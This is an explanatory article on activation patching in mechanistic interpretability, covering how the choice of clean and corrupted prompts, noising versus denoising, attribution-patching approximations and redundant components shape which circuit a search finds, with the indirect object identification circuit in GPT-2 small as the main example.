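# How the choice of clean and corrupted prompts decides what an activation-patching circuit explains

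## What is activation patching, and what are the two prompts for?

Activation patching is a method for finding the parts of a neural network that produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of the intermediate values it computes, and inserts them into a second run on a different input. If the output of the second run changes, the inserted values carried information that the behaviour depends on. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model does from its internal computations. Researchers use it mostly on language models. The terms "interchange intervention", "causal tracing", "resample ablation" and "causal mediation analysis" refer to the same basic operation or a close variant of it.

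### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a long list of numbers called a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of a shared channel, the residual stream. Each token position has a vector in this stream, and each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Attention heads move information between positions, so the vector at the end of a sentence can contain information about a name near the beginning. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one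 score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the one the model rates most likely to come next.

An activation is any of these intermediate vectors, such as the output of one head at one position. The stream after any layer equals the original token vectors plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field). So a researcher can patch one term of the sum and leave the other terms in that layer alone. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model in which researchers found some of the best-known circuits, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so there are 144 heads to try.

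### Patching step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model completes with "Rome". It goes like this:

1. Pick a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, which differs from it in some chosen respect. Here the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted one is "The Louvre is in", which calls for "Paris".
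2. Run the model on one of the prompts and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the other prompt. At one chosen component, say the MLP layer in layer 6, discard the output the model has just computed and insert the saved one. Everything after that point runs normally on the altered stream.
4. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from the same run without the patch.
5. Repeat for the next component, until every layer or head has had its turn.

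The usual measure for step 4 is the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one, in this case "Rome" minus "Paris". Suppose the difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, and inserting one clean MLP output into the corrupted run raises the difference to 2. The patch has closed 6 of the 8 points between the two runs, or three quarters. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, report logit differences on this scale, where 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour.

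Taking the difference between the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" cancels the effect of any component that raises the scores of all cities equally, so researchers can focus on whatever favours one city over the other. Heimersheim and Nanda point out a weakness in this measure. A patch that merely damages the corrupted run will tend to lower the score of "Paris", the answer that run favoured, and this looks like a partial recovery of "Rome". They suggest checking the two scores individually.

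### Noising and denoising

The saved activations in step 2 can come from either prompt. In denoising, the researcher inserts activations from the clean Colosseum prompt into the Louvre run and looks for the patch that brings "Rome" back. In noising, the researcher inserts Louvre activations into the Colosseum run and looks for the patch that makes "Rome" disappear. Denoising therefore tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary for that behaviour.

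Noising and denoising can find different components. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy case in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so a noising sweep finds both. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output doesn't restore the completion, because "Peace" is still missing from that position and the neuron has only one of the two words to combine. Restoring the neuron's output is enough, because that output already includes the effect of everything that fed into it.

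When components are redundant, denoising has the advantage instead. If either of two heads can do a job alone, noising one changes nothing because the other is still intact, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports roughly this arrangement in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over when the heads that normally do the job are disabled. A component can therefore look irrelevant in one direction and important in the other, even with the same two prompts.

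### Paths and circuits

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it, so it is hard to tell whether a head acts on the output directly or through a later head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which lets the swapped activation reach only chosen later components. For example, a researcher can send a head's swapped output to the final logits while every other head still receives the original.

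*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the idea to any set of paths from input to output. The method duplicates each part of the computation that feeds more than one later part, until every path has its own copy of the input. The researcher then puts the clean prompt into the copies on the paths they believe are important, and the corrupted prompt into all the others. If those are the right paths, the output should barely change. The paper's formal definition of a claim about which paths matter includes the distribution that the prompt pairs come from, so changing the pairs changes the claim.

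Researchers use these experiments to find a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections responsible for some behaviour. The standard example comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied indirect object identification (IOI), the task of continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. Their circuit for the task consists of 26 attention heads. To test a circuit like this, researchers replace the activations of everything outside it and measure the share of the model's performance that remains, which they call faithfulness.

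### Why researchers swap activations instead of deleting them

In ablation, the simpler experiment, researchers set a component's output to zero and see how the model's behavior changes. But zero is not a neutral value. Wang and colleagues note that later components may rely on a head's typical output as a kind of constant, so zeroing the head can disturb them for reasons unrelated to the task, and in practice they got noisy results. The usual fix is mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. For example, a head's average output over many sentences about different landmarks no longer identifies any one landmark, though it may still reflect that a landmark was mentioned. Averaging removes what varies across the reference set and keeps what stays constant, so what gets removed depends on which reference set the researchers choose.

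*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zeroing for its main measurements. It acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value and repeats the main experiments with mean ablation as a check.

The larger trouble with deletion is that an activation usually carries several things at once. Heimersheim and Nanda list some of what the activations on "The Colosseum is in" must contain: that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, that the sentence states a fact about a location. Zero out a component and the answer "Rome" may vanish because the component held any one of these. The experiment cannot tell them apart. A swap can, provided the second prompt shares everything with the first except the item of interest, because the replacement activation then still reflects an English sentence about a location and only the landmark is different. A second, smaller benefit is that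 the inserted values come from a real sentence, so they tend to push the model less far from its normal operation than a row of zeros does. (Some early work produced the corrupted run by adding random noise to the token vectors instead of writing a second prompt.)

Two lines of work brought the swap into language-model research around 2020. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used it to study gender bias. They borrowed it from the statistics of medical trials, where analysts separate a drug's direct effect from its effect through something else, such as the aspirin a patient takes for the drug's side effects. In their example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1%. When "man" replaces "nurse", "she" falls to 2.4% and "he" rises to 31.5%. They then kept "nurse" in the sentence but set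 a single neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man", and measured how much of the shift came through that neuron alone. They ran similar tests on attention heads, using sentences in which "she" becomes "he", and found that intervening on 10 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

The other line of work started from hypotheses about algorithms. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, named the operation an interchange intervention. They swapped single vectors between examples inside BERT, a language model from Google, to test whether one location stored the relation between two words, such as the fact that every pug is a dog. After about 7 million swaps at the most promising location, they found several subsets of their 2,678 examples on which the model behaved as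 the hypothesis predicted. The largest subset had 98 examples, so this was a partial success at best.

A year later, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used a small example to show what a swap can establish. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that some location inside it holds the sum of the first two. We run the network on 1, 2, 3, but replace the activation at that location with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location holds only the first number, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. The swap can separate the two hypotheses because the second input changes both of the first two numbers. If it changed only the first, both hypotheses would predict the same output.

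### One clean prompt, three searches

There are far more ways to vary a sentence than to vary three numbers. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this, without measurements, by pairing the Colosseum sentence with each of three other prompts.

Pairing a prompt about a landmark in Rome with "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark if the language, wording and kind of fact stay the same. Patching each of the model's components in turn should then identify those that register which landmark the sentence names and those that retrieve its location. The natural measure compares the model's output scores for "Rome" and "Paris".

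Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same words in Italian, changes the language but keeps the landmark. Patching then finds where the model stores the language of the prompt. The machinery that recalls where the Colosseum stands may well behave the same way in both runs. If so, patching won't reveal it, although it was the main finding with the Louvre prompt. The Italian pair is also awkward to use because a tokeniser built mainly for English will probably split the Italian words into a different number of pieces, so positions in the two sentences no longer line up.

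The last pair needs a slightly longer clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", with "The Colosseum is in the country of" as the corrupted prompt. The landmark and language stay the same, but the requested attribute changes from the city, "Rome", to the country, "Italy". The search should therefore find the components that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, advises removing the relevant information from the corrupted input and otherwise keeping it as close as possible to the clean one. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the same rule and also holds format and length constant, so that any change in the output must come from the altered information. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark that pairs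 each test input with a fixed counterfactual, which keeps the evaluation consistent.

This is sound advice, but it assumes the researcher already knows which information is relevant. For the Colosseum sentence, there are at least three defensible answers, and the clean prompt doesn't help the researcher choose between them. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". Yet researchers commonly name a circuit after the behaviour on the clean prompt. That behaviour doesn't identify what the circuit explains, because the same clean prompt can be used in three different searches.

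## Why does a patch respond only to what differs between the prompts?

Suppose a component's activation is *a* on the clean prompt and *a′* on the corrupted prompt. Noising replaces *a* with *a′* in the clean run. If the two are equal, every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the output cannot change. The same is true of denoising. A head that has the same activation on both prompts therefore scores exactly zero, even if the model could not do the task without it.

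Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives a pair of prompts for which some of these zeros are predictable. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John". GPT-2 passes information only from earlier positions to later ones, so all activations before the changed name are identical in the two prompts, and patching them does nothing. Patching between these prompts also reveals nothing about how the model recognises that a name should come next, since that is true of both.

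### The difference times the gradient

When the two activations do differ, the size of the effect depends on how the rest of the model responds. Hold everything else in the clean run fixed, let later layers recompute as usual, and treat the metric *m* as a function of this one activation. The exact effect of noising is *m*(*a′*) − *m*(*a*). For a small change, this is roughly

effect ≈ (*a′* − *a*) · ∇*m*(*a*)

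The gradient ∇*m*(*a*) lists how fast the metric rises as each number in the activation rises. The dot means we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products.

Suppose an activation has two entries, (5, 1) on the clean prompt and (5, −1) on the corrupted one, and the metric's gradient is (3, 2). The estimated effect is 0 × 3 + (−2) × 2 = −4. The metric is more sensitive to the first entry than to the second, but the first contributes nothing because it is the same on both prompts. A component therefore gets a nonzero estimate only if its activation differs between the prompts and the metric is sensitive to that difference.

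Researchers also use the formula as a shortcut, known as attribution patching. Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. The formula needs one run on each prompt plus one backward pass, the procedure that computes all the gradients at once. Nanda estimates that for GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, testing every head at every position this way is about 30,000 times faster. (Nanda's version denoises, so it takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt and subtracts the activations the other way round. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the noising form given above.)

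### Where the approximation fails

The formula extends a straight line from a single point, but the true response is usually curved. Nanda found the estimate decent for small pieces of the model, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream at a position. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and exact scores for individual connections. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. When they gradually changed one of the worst outliers from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so the slope at the start overstated the full effect.

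Underestimates are worse for a search, because the researcher never looks at the component again. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe the simplest case. If the gradient is zero on the clean prompt, the score is zero even when the activation changes a great deal and the gradient on the corrupted prompt is large. With some metrics this happens to every component at once. For example, a metric that measures the divergence between the patched model's output and the normal output is at its minimum before any patch, so all gradients are zero there. Hanna and colleagues fix this by averaging the gradient over points on the path between the two inputs. Kramár and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two further sources of missed components. One is a saturated attention head, which already puts nearly all its attention on one token, so a small change to its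 input barely affects it although a full swap would. The other is a component whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel.

Work from 2026 has made the size of the error more predictable. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write δ for the difference *a′* − *a* and expand the exact effect one step further:

effect = δ · ∇*m*(*a*) + ½ δᵀ*H*δ + remainder

Here *H* holds the second derivatives of the metric, which measure how the gradient changes with the activation. They found that the middle term accounts for most of the error, and that it comes from nonlinearities later in the network. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function was nearly useless for predicting it (r = 0.04), and a correction based on that curvature made the estimate worse. Computing the middle term directly takes one extra backward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits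 the swap into five steps cut the error by up to 82%.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in their GPT-2 example, and that a given component's error tended to be consistent from one prompt to the next. So they patched a few components exactly and used the errors they found to correct the others. For average effects over many factual prompts, corrections learned this way removed 75% to 79% of the error.

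The result still depends on the pair of prompts. Every term in the expansion contains δ, the difference between their activations, and the remainder shrinks with the cube of δ's length. A bad approximation can overstate or understate the effect of a difference, but where the activations are the same, the estimate, the correction and the exact patch all give zero.

### A toy model

A model small enough to work out by hand shows what this does to a search. Let *p* and *t* be two properties of a prompt, each either +1 or −1. The model chooses between two names, and its logit difference is

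*m* = 2*p* + *t*

Head A carries *p*, head B carries *t*, and head C adds 4 to the logits of both names. On the clean prompt both properties are +1, so *m* = 3. Since *m* is linear, the difference-times-gradient formula is exact here. When a prompt pair flips *p*, A's value changes by −2 and the gradient is 2, so the effect is −4.

There are three ways to build a corrupted prompt from these properties. Noising each head in turn changes *m* as follows:

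| The corrupted prompt flips | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* only | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| *t* only | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| both | −4 | −2 | 0 |

A researcher who flips only *p* will report a circuit with one head, A, while someone who flips only *t* will report a circuit with just B. Both are right about the model, even though their circuits share no heads.

Flipping both properties finds both heads but doesn't show which head carries which property. A different model, with *m* = *p* + 2*t*, in which A carries *t* and B carries *p*, would produce the same bottom row. Patching with the two narrow pairs distinguishes the two models.

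Patching with the three pairs above doesn't reveal head C, because C's activation is the same on both prompts and because the logit difference cancels points added equally to both names. Suppose C adds its 4 points to each name's score whenever a sentence calls for a name and adds nothing otherwise, and that the two names score 5.5 and 2.5 on the clean prompt. If a researcher keeps one of those pairs but measures the right name's score alone, patching C leaves that score at 5.5. If the researcher instead keeps the logit difference but chooses a corrupted prompt that doesn't call for a name, patching C lowers the scores to 1.5 and −1.5, but their difference is still 3. C's effect is visible only when the researcher changes both the pair and the metric, and then the right name's score drops from 5.5 to 1.5.

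Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" (answer "Germany") and "Joe Biden is the leader of" (answer "America"). Patching between these finds the components that represent which politician is named. It misses components that represent the sentence being about a political leader or the answer being a country, because both are true of each prompt. A component that raises the scores of all countries would be like C, because comparing "Germany" with "America" also cancels its effect.

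In GPT-2 small, the measured effect of an induction head (a head that looks for earlier occurrences of a token) can depend on whether the corrupted prompt removes a repeated name. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) noised all 144 heads on the indirect object task. When the corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated, one of the circuit's four known induction heads had the second-largest effect of any head. All four fell outside the top 26 when the corrupted prompts only swapped the two names, which left a repetition in both the clean and corrupted prompts.

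### When a component carries the difference and still shows nothing

A component that shows an effect when patched must carry some of the difference between the prompts, but a component can carry some of that difference without showing an effect. In the toy model, each head's contribution adds to the total, so patching one head has the same effect regardless of the other heads. Real components often depend on one another, so the effect of patching one can depend on the others.

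Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two basic cases as AND and OR gates. Let A and B be components whose value is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. With an AND gate, the behaviour appears only if both are 1, while with an OR gate it appears if at least one is. The table lists both gates alongside a plain sum, as in the toy model.

| | AND | OR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with A and B both clean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
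| Output with only one of them clean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with both corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of noising A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of denoising A | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Patching A alone can leave the output unchanged even though A carries the full difference between the prompts and the output depends on it. This happens with noising when A and B feed an OR gate, because B keeps the output on, and with denoising when they feed an AND gate, because B keeps the output off.

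Denoising one input to an AND gate fails to restore the output only if the prompt pair changes both inputs. The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit is an AND gate, which is why denoising against random words found the neuron but not the head that supplies it with "Nobel". Heimersheim and Nanda suggest corrupting one word at a time, which shows which part supplies which word. If only "Nobel" changes, "Peace" is present in both runs, and restoring the head's output is enough to bring back "Prize". If only "Peace" changes, the head copies "Nobel" on both prompts, so patching it does nothing, while restoring the vector for "Peace" brings back "Prize".

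Vaidyanathan and colleagues turned this into a general result. For any component, they show that

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

With two components, A and B, the interaction is the output when both are clean, minus the two outputs when only one is clean, plus the output when both are corrupted. It is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for a sum. In a full model, A is the patched component and B is everything that reaches later layers without passing through it. The interaction is provably no larger than the product of the change in A, the change in B and the curvature of the computation that follows, so it is zero if either change is zero.

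Noising and denoising should therefore agree more when the two prompts are more similar, which is roughly what the experiments showed. The researchers ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by each method. For subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the indirect object task, it was 0.919 when they swapped the names and 0.509 when they used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three unrelated names was only 0.15. Prompts that differ more vary more of what the model might be using, but they also make each head's score depend more on whether the researcher noised or denoised.

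In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the disagreement between noising and denoising to sort connections into types. A connection that appears only under noising belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only under denoising to an OR gate, and one that appears under both to a sum, which they call an ADDER gate. They tested these labels on the indirect object task by deleting connections. Deleting one input of an AND gate did about as much damage as deleting two, while deleting one input of an OR gate did very little. The AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, and the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function.

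If one search keeps many more connections than the other, the sorting will misclassify some sums as gates, so Chen and colleagues had to keep the two circuits about the same size. Their method did not clearly improve faithfulness, because a circuit can reproduce the behaviour with only one input of each OR gate. But removing their circuit from the model reduced performance more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone, which suggests that noising had left working alternatives in the model.

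### Redundant causes and backups

OR gates pose an old problem in the philosophy of causation, which Mueller (2024) introduces with a standard example in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock was a cause. Patching one component at a time applies the same test, so it can miss both inputs to an OR gate.

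This can happen without a strict OR gate. Mueller imagines two neurons that each push a third close to its ceiling. Removing either one barely lowers the third neuron's activation, so the search discards both. (Attribution patching would do no better, since the gradient there is also close to zero.) The choice of prompts also affects whether components look redundant. In another of Mueller's examples, a detector for geography terms and a detector for political terms both feed a component that predicts country names. The two detectors may be interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, but more varied prompts can separate them.

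A backup head is a slightly different case, which philosophers call preemption. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it had she missed. Mueller argues that an ordinary search will find the main component in such a case but will miss the backup until someone disables the main one. However, the search finds the main component only if the backup is imperfect, because a perfect backup would hide both. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which later components made up for about 70% of the loss, which left 30% of the main component's effect visible.

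Mueller argues that missing even a few components in a large search could matter, because the misses may not be random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, a search will keep overlooking those kinds. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated the simultaneous case in a large language model, where components with similar effects usually add up and so can still be detected one at a time. Chen and colleagues later reported OR gates in GPT-2 small, which is some evidence that the simultaneous case does occur, at least between connections.

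Mueller advises patching in both directions, and the results of Vaidyanathan and colleagues support this. The strongest name mover, a head that copies a name from earlier in the sentence to the output, had the largest denoising effect of any head (2.58) but ranked only twelfth under noising, with an effect of 0.29. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising. But denoising missed other heads. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name ranked in the top 26 under noising, and only one of them did under denoising.

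Patching in both directions still changes only one component at a time, and the backups did not all behave alike. When the researchers disabled the name movers, the effect of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup. Three of the four heads that behave most like name movers hardly changed. No score from the intact model would have separated these cases. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this limit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, showing that scores for single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Their method removes the main components first and then looks for others whose importance grows. It recovered the known backups on the indirect object task, though it needs a set of main components to start from.

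In *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues proposed a method that does not need that starting set. While they patch a component, they hold some of the components downstream of it at their pre-patch values, so these fixed components, called witnesses, cannot compensate. In the story of the rocks, this amounts to stipulating that Billy's rock never hits, so the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw. Since researchers rarely know which components would compensate, the method averages over many choices of witnesses. It also patches sets of components together, as well as single ones.

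This test used the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with a third name replacing the second mention of the subject. Ordinary noising gave the backups a score of 0.74 and the name movers 0.14, as if the backups contributed more. Using witnesses reversed the order, with the name movers at 1.16 and the backups at 0.60. The order with witnesses agrees with the account that Wang and colleagues reached by disabling whole groups of heads.

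The reversal did not lead to better circuits for that model. When the researchers trained a search procedure on these scores, holding all eligible witnesses fixed made its circuits worse on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B by all three of their measures. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to the task but less faithful. Scoring sets of components together, starting with large sets and shrinking them, helped on all three models. Even then, with one fixed configuration per model, the procedure only roughly matched exact noising of single heads on average, although it was four to seven times faster on Llama.

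Witnesses also leave the role of the prompt pair unchanged. The new score is still the difference between a run with the component's clean activation and a run with its corrupted activation, and the witnesses have the same values in both. If the component's two activations are equal, the runs are identical and the score is zero, so no choice of witnesses would have revealed head C.

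## In indirect object identification, what does replacing the names reveal?

The IOI sentences in Wang and colleagues' paper all follow the pattern of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mary is the indirect object (IO). John is the subject (S), and his two mentions are called S1 and S2. END is the last position, here the word "to", where the model has to predict the name.

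The researchers generated these sentences from 15 templates. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each template comes in two orders, with the IO named first or second, so a model that always picked the second name would fail half the time. Every name is a single token, which keeps the positions aligned when two sentences share a template.

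### The circuit

A three-step procedure is enough to find the right name:

1. List the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues argue that the 26 heads in their circuit carry out this procedure, and they sort the heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At S2, attend back to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before |
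| Previous token heads | 2 | At the word after S1, store which name came just before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | At S2, use that stored name to find the word after S1, which gives a second signal of the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At END, attend to S2 and steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At END, attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
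| Negative name mover heads | 2 | At END, attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy names mainly when the regular name movers are disabled |

The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They first used path patching to send each head's activation from a corrupted prompt directly to the logits. Patching three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, written as layer.head and counted from zero) greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching two others greatly increased it. On average, the three heads put 59% of their attention on the indirect object. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

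The researchers next looked for what directs the name movers' attention. They patched each earlier head's path into the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Four heads mattered, and patching all four made the name movers attend more to S1 and less to the IO. These S-inhibition heads take their information from S2, so the researchers traced which heads write to that position and found the duplicate token and induction heads. The information the S-inhibition heads pass on includes both the name to avoid and its position.

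### What the ABC prompts change

The corrupted prompts in these searches were ABC prompts, which replace the original names with three unrelated ones. For example, the corrupted version of the sentence about Mary and John might be "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". This changes the names and removes the repetition. The template and grammar stay the same, and a person's name is still a natural continuation.

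The two changes expose different parts of the circuit. A name mover copies "Mary" in the clean run and some other name in the corrupted run, so patching it removes support for "Mary". A duplicate token head detects a repeated name in the clean run but has none to detect in the corrupted run. If both prompts had contained a repeated name, patching would have missed the signal that some name repeats. This is consistent with the low ranking of the induction heads when the corrupted prompts only swapped the names.

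Wang and colleagues also used ABC prompts for mean ablation, replacing each removed head's activation with its average over ABC sentences built from the same template. A simplified example shows why they didn't average over IOI sentences. Suppose a duplicate token head writes two numbers at S2. The first is 1 if the name has occurred before and 0 if it hasn't. The second is +1 if the earlier mention was the first name in the sentence, −1 if it was the second, and 0 if there was no earlier mention.

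| | Name has occurred before | Which mention it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sentence, S1 named first | 1 | +1 |
| Average over IOI sentences | 1 | 0 |
| Average over ABC sentences | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the head's output with the IOI average removes the information about which name repeats, but later heads still receive the information that a name repeats. The ABC average removes both. The researchers learned this from an early version of the work, in which they averaged over IOI sentences and removing the duplicate token and induction heads seemed to have little effect.

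They averaged within each template to preserve the grammar. The same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, so averaging across templates would have blurred the grammar as well as the names.

The ABC contrast is still in use, but the label no longer always refers to the same prompts. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, provides eight corrupted versions of each IOI sentence and uses the one labelled ABC to evaluate circuit-finding methods. That version replaces only S2, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The clean and corrupted prompts are identical before S2, so patching a previous token head at the word after S1 has no effect. With three new names, the same patch can reveal the head's role.

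### Why Mary rather than John, but not why a name

An IOI sentence uses much more of the model than these 26 heads. In *How to Think About Activation Patching*, Nanda lists other things GPT-2 small probably computes on such a sentence: that the text is English, that this is the second clause, that "John" is a more common word than "Mary", and that the next word should be a name. Most of this is the same whichever person is the indirect object. Patching therefore shows how the model finds the right name given that it is already doing this task, but not how it recognises the task.

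Using the logit difference as the metric narrows the question further. A component that detects that a name should come next would be like head C in the toy model, hidden by both the prompt pair and the metric. Nanda also lists a general tendency to repeat any name already in the text. Replacing all the names stops this tendency from favoring Mary and John, because neither appears in the corrupted sentence. But if both names' logits fall by the same amount, the logit difference doesn't change.

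Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. Their logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary" over "John", so "John" gets little of the remaining probability, and most of it must go to other words. The circuit addresses the odds between the two names. Explaining why names get about half of the probability, and why other words get the rest, requires a different pair of prompts and a different metric.

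Some other omissions are unrelated to the prompts. The researchers studied only attention heads and left the MLP layers running normally in every test. Yet when they disabled all the MLP layers after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name.

Even on the choice between Mary and John, the circuit accounts for the model's correct answers better than for its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran the 26-head circuit with all other heads replaced by their ABC averages. The circuit agreed with GPT-2 small 99.5% of the time when the model chose the right name, but only 15.2% of the time when it chose the wrong one, giving the right answer in the remaining cases. The model tends to make mistakes when it scores the two names almost equally, so a small disturbance could flip its choice, but the circuit still matched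 mistakes less often than correct choices that were equally close.

They then restored 63 of the omitted activations, each for one head at one position. On a separate test set of 26,000 sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong, the circuit now reproduced 75.1% of the model's mistakes, up from 14.2%. Its agreement with the model on the sentences the model got right fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one case they traced, the restored heads changed where the S-inhibition heads and name movers attended, and the circuit then made the full model's mistake, answering "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Averaging over many ABC sentences removes what is specific to any one sentence, so it may well erase the cause of a mistake that depends on particular names or wording.

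### Other ways to change the names

ABC prompts are one of several options. Heimersheim and Nanda list eight corrupted versions of "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", along with the property each one traces. The table below shows each version in full with its expected answer.

| Corrupted sentence | Right answer | Property traced |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to | Alice | The values of the names |
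| Alice and Mary went to the store. Alice gave a bottle of milk to | Mary | The values of the names |
| Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a bottle of milk to | Bob | The values of the names |
| John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to | John | The value and position of the IO |
| Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to | John | The value of the IO, but not its position |
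| John and Mary went to the store. Alice gave a bottle of milk to | None | Whether a name repeats at all |
| Alice and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to | None | Whether a name repeats at all |
| Alice and Bob went to the store. Charlie gave a bottle of milk to | None | All relevant components |

The first three sentences use new names but keep the structure. Replacing Mary with Alice changes only the indirect object, replacing John changes only the subject, and replacing both names changes both. Because the person named first still gives the milk, patching finds the components that represent who the people are but misses any that represent only the position of the repeated name.

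Changing the giver from John to Mary alters one word but reverses the roles. The right answer changes from "Mary" to "John" and moves from the second name in the sentence to the first, so we can't tell from this pair whether a component that shows an effect carries the name or the position. As with the Colosseum and the Louvre, a patch that only damages the corrupted run can also look like a partial recovery. Nanda finds an ABC prompt easier to reason about because the corrupted run has no indirect object to identify.

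The prompt "Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to" is easy to misread because the description beside it in the original table doesn't match. It describes moving the names without changing which is the subject and which is the indirect object (IO). That would produce "Mary and John" followed by "John gave", where Mary is still the answer but now comes first. In the actual prompt, Mary is the giver and John is the answer, and he comes second, as Mary did in the clean prompt. The IO's value has changed but its position hasn't, which matches the property listed. A researcher who followed the description would instead change the position and keep the value, the reverse of what they wanted.

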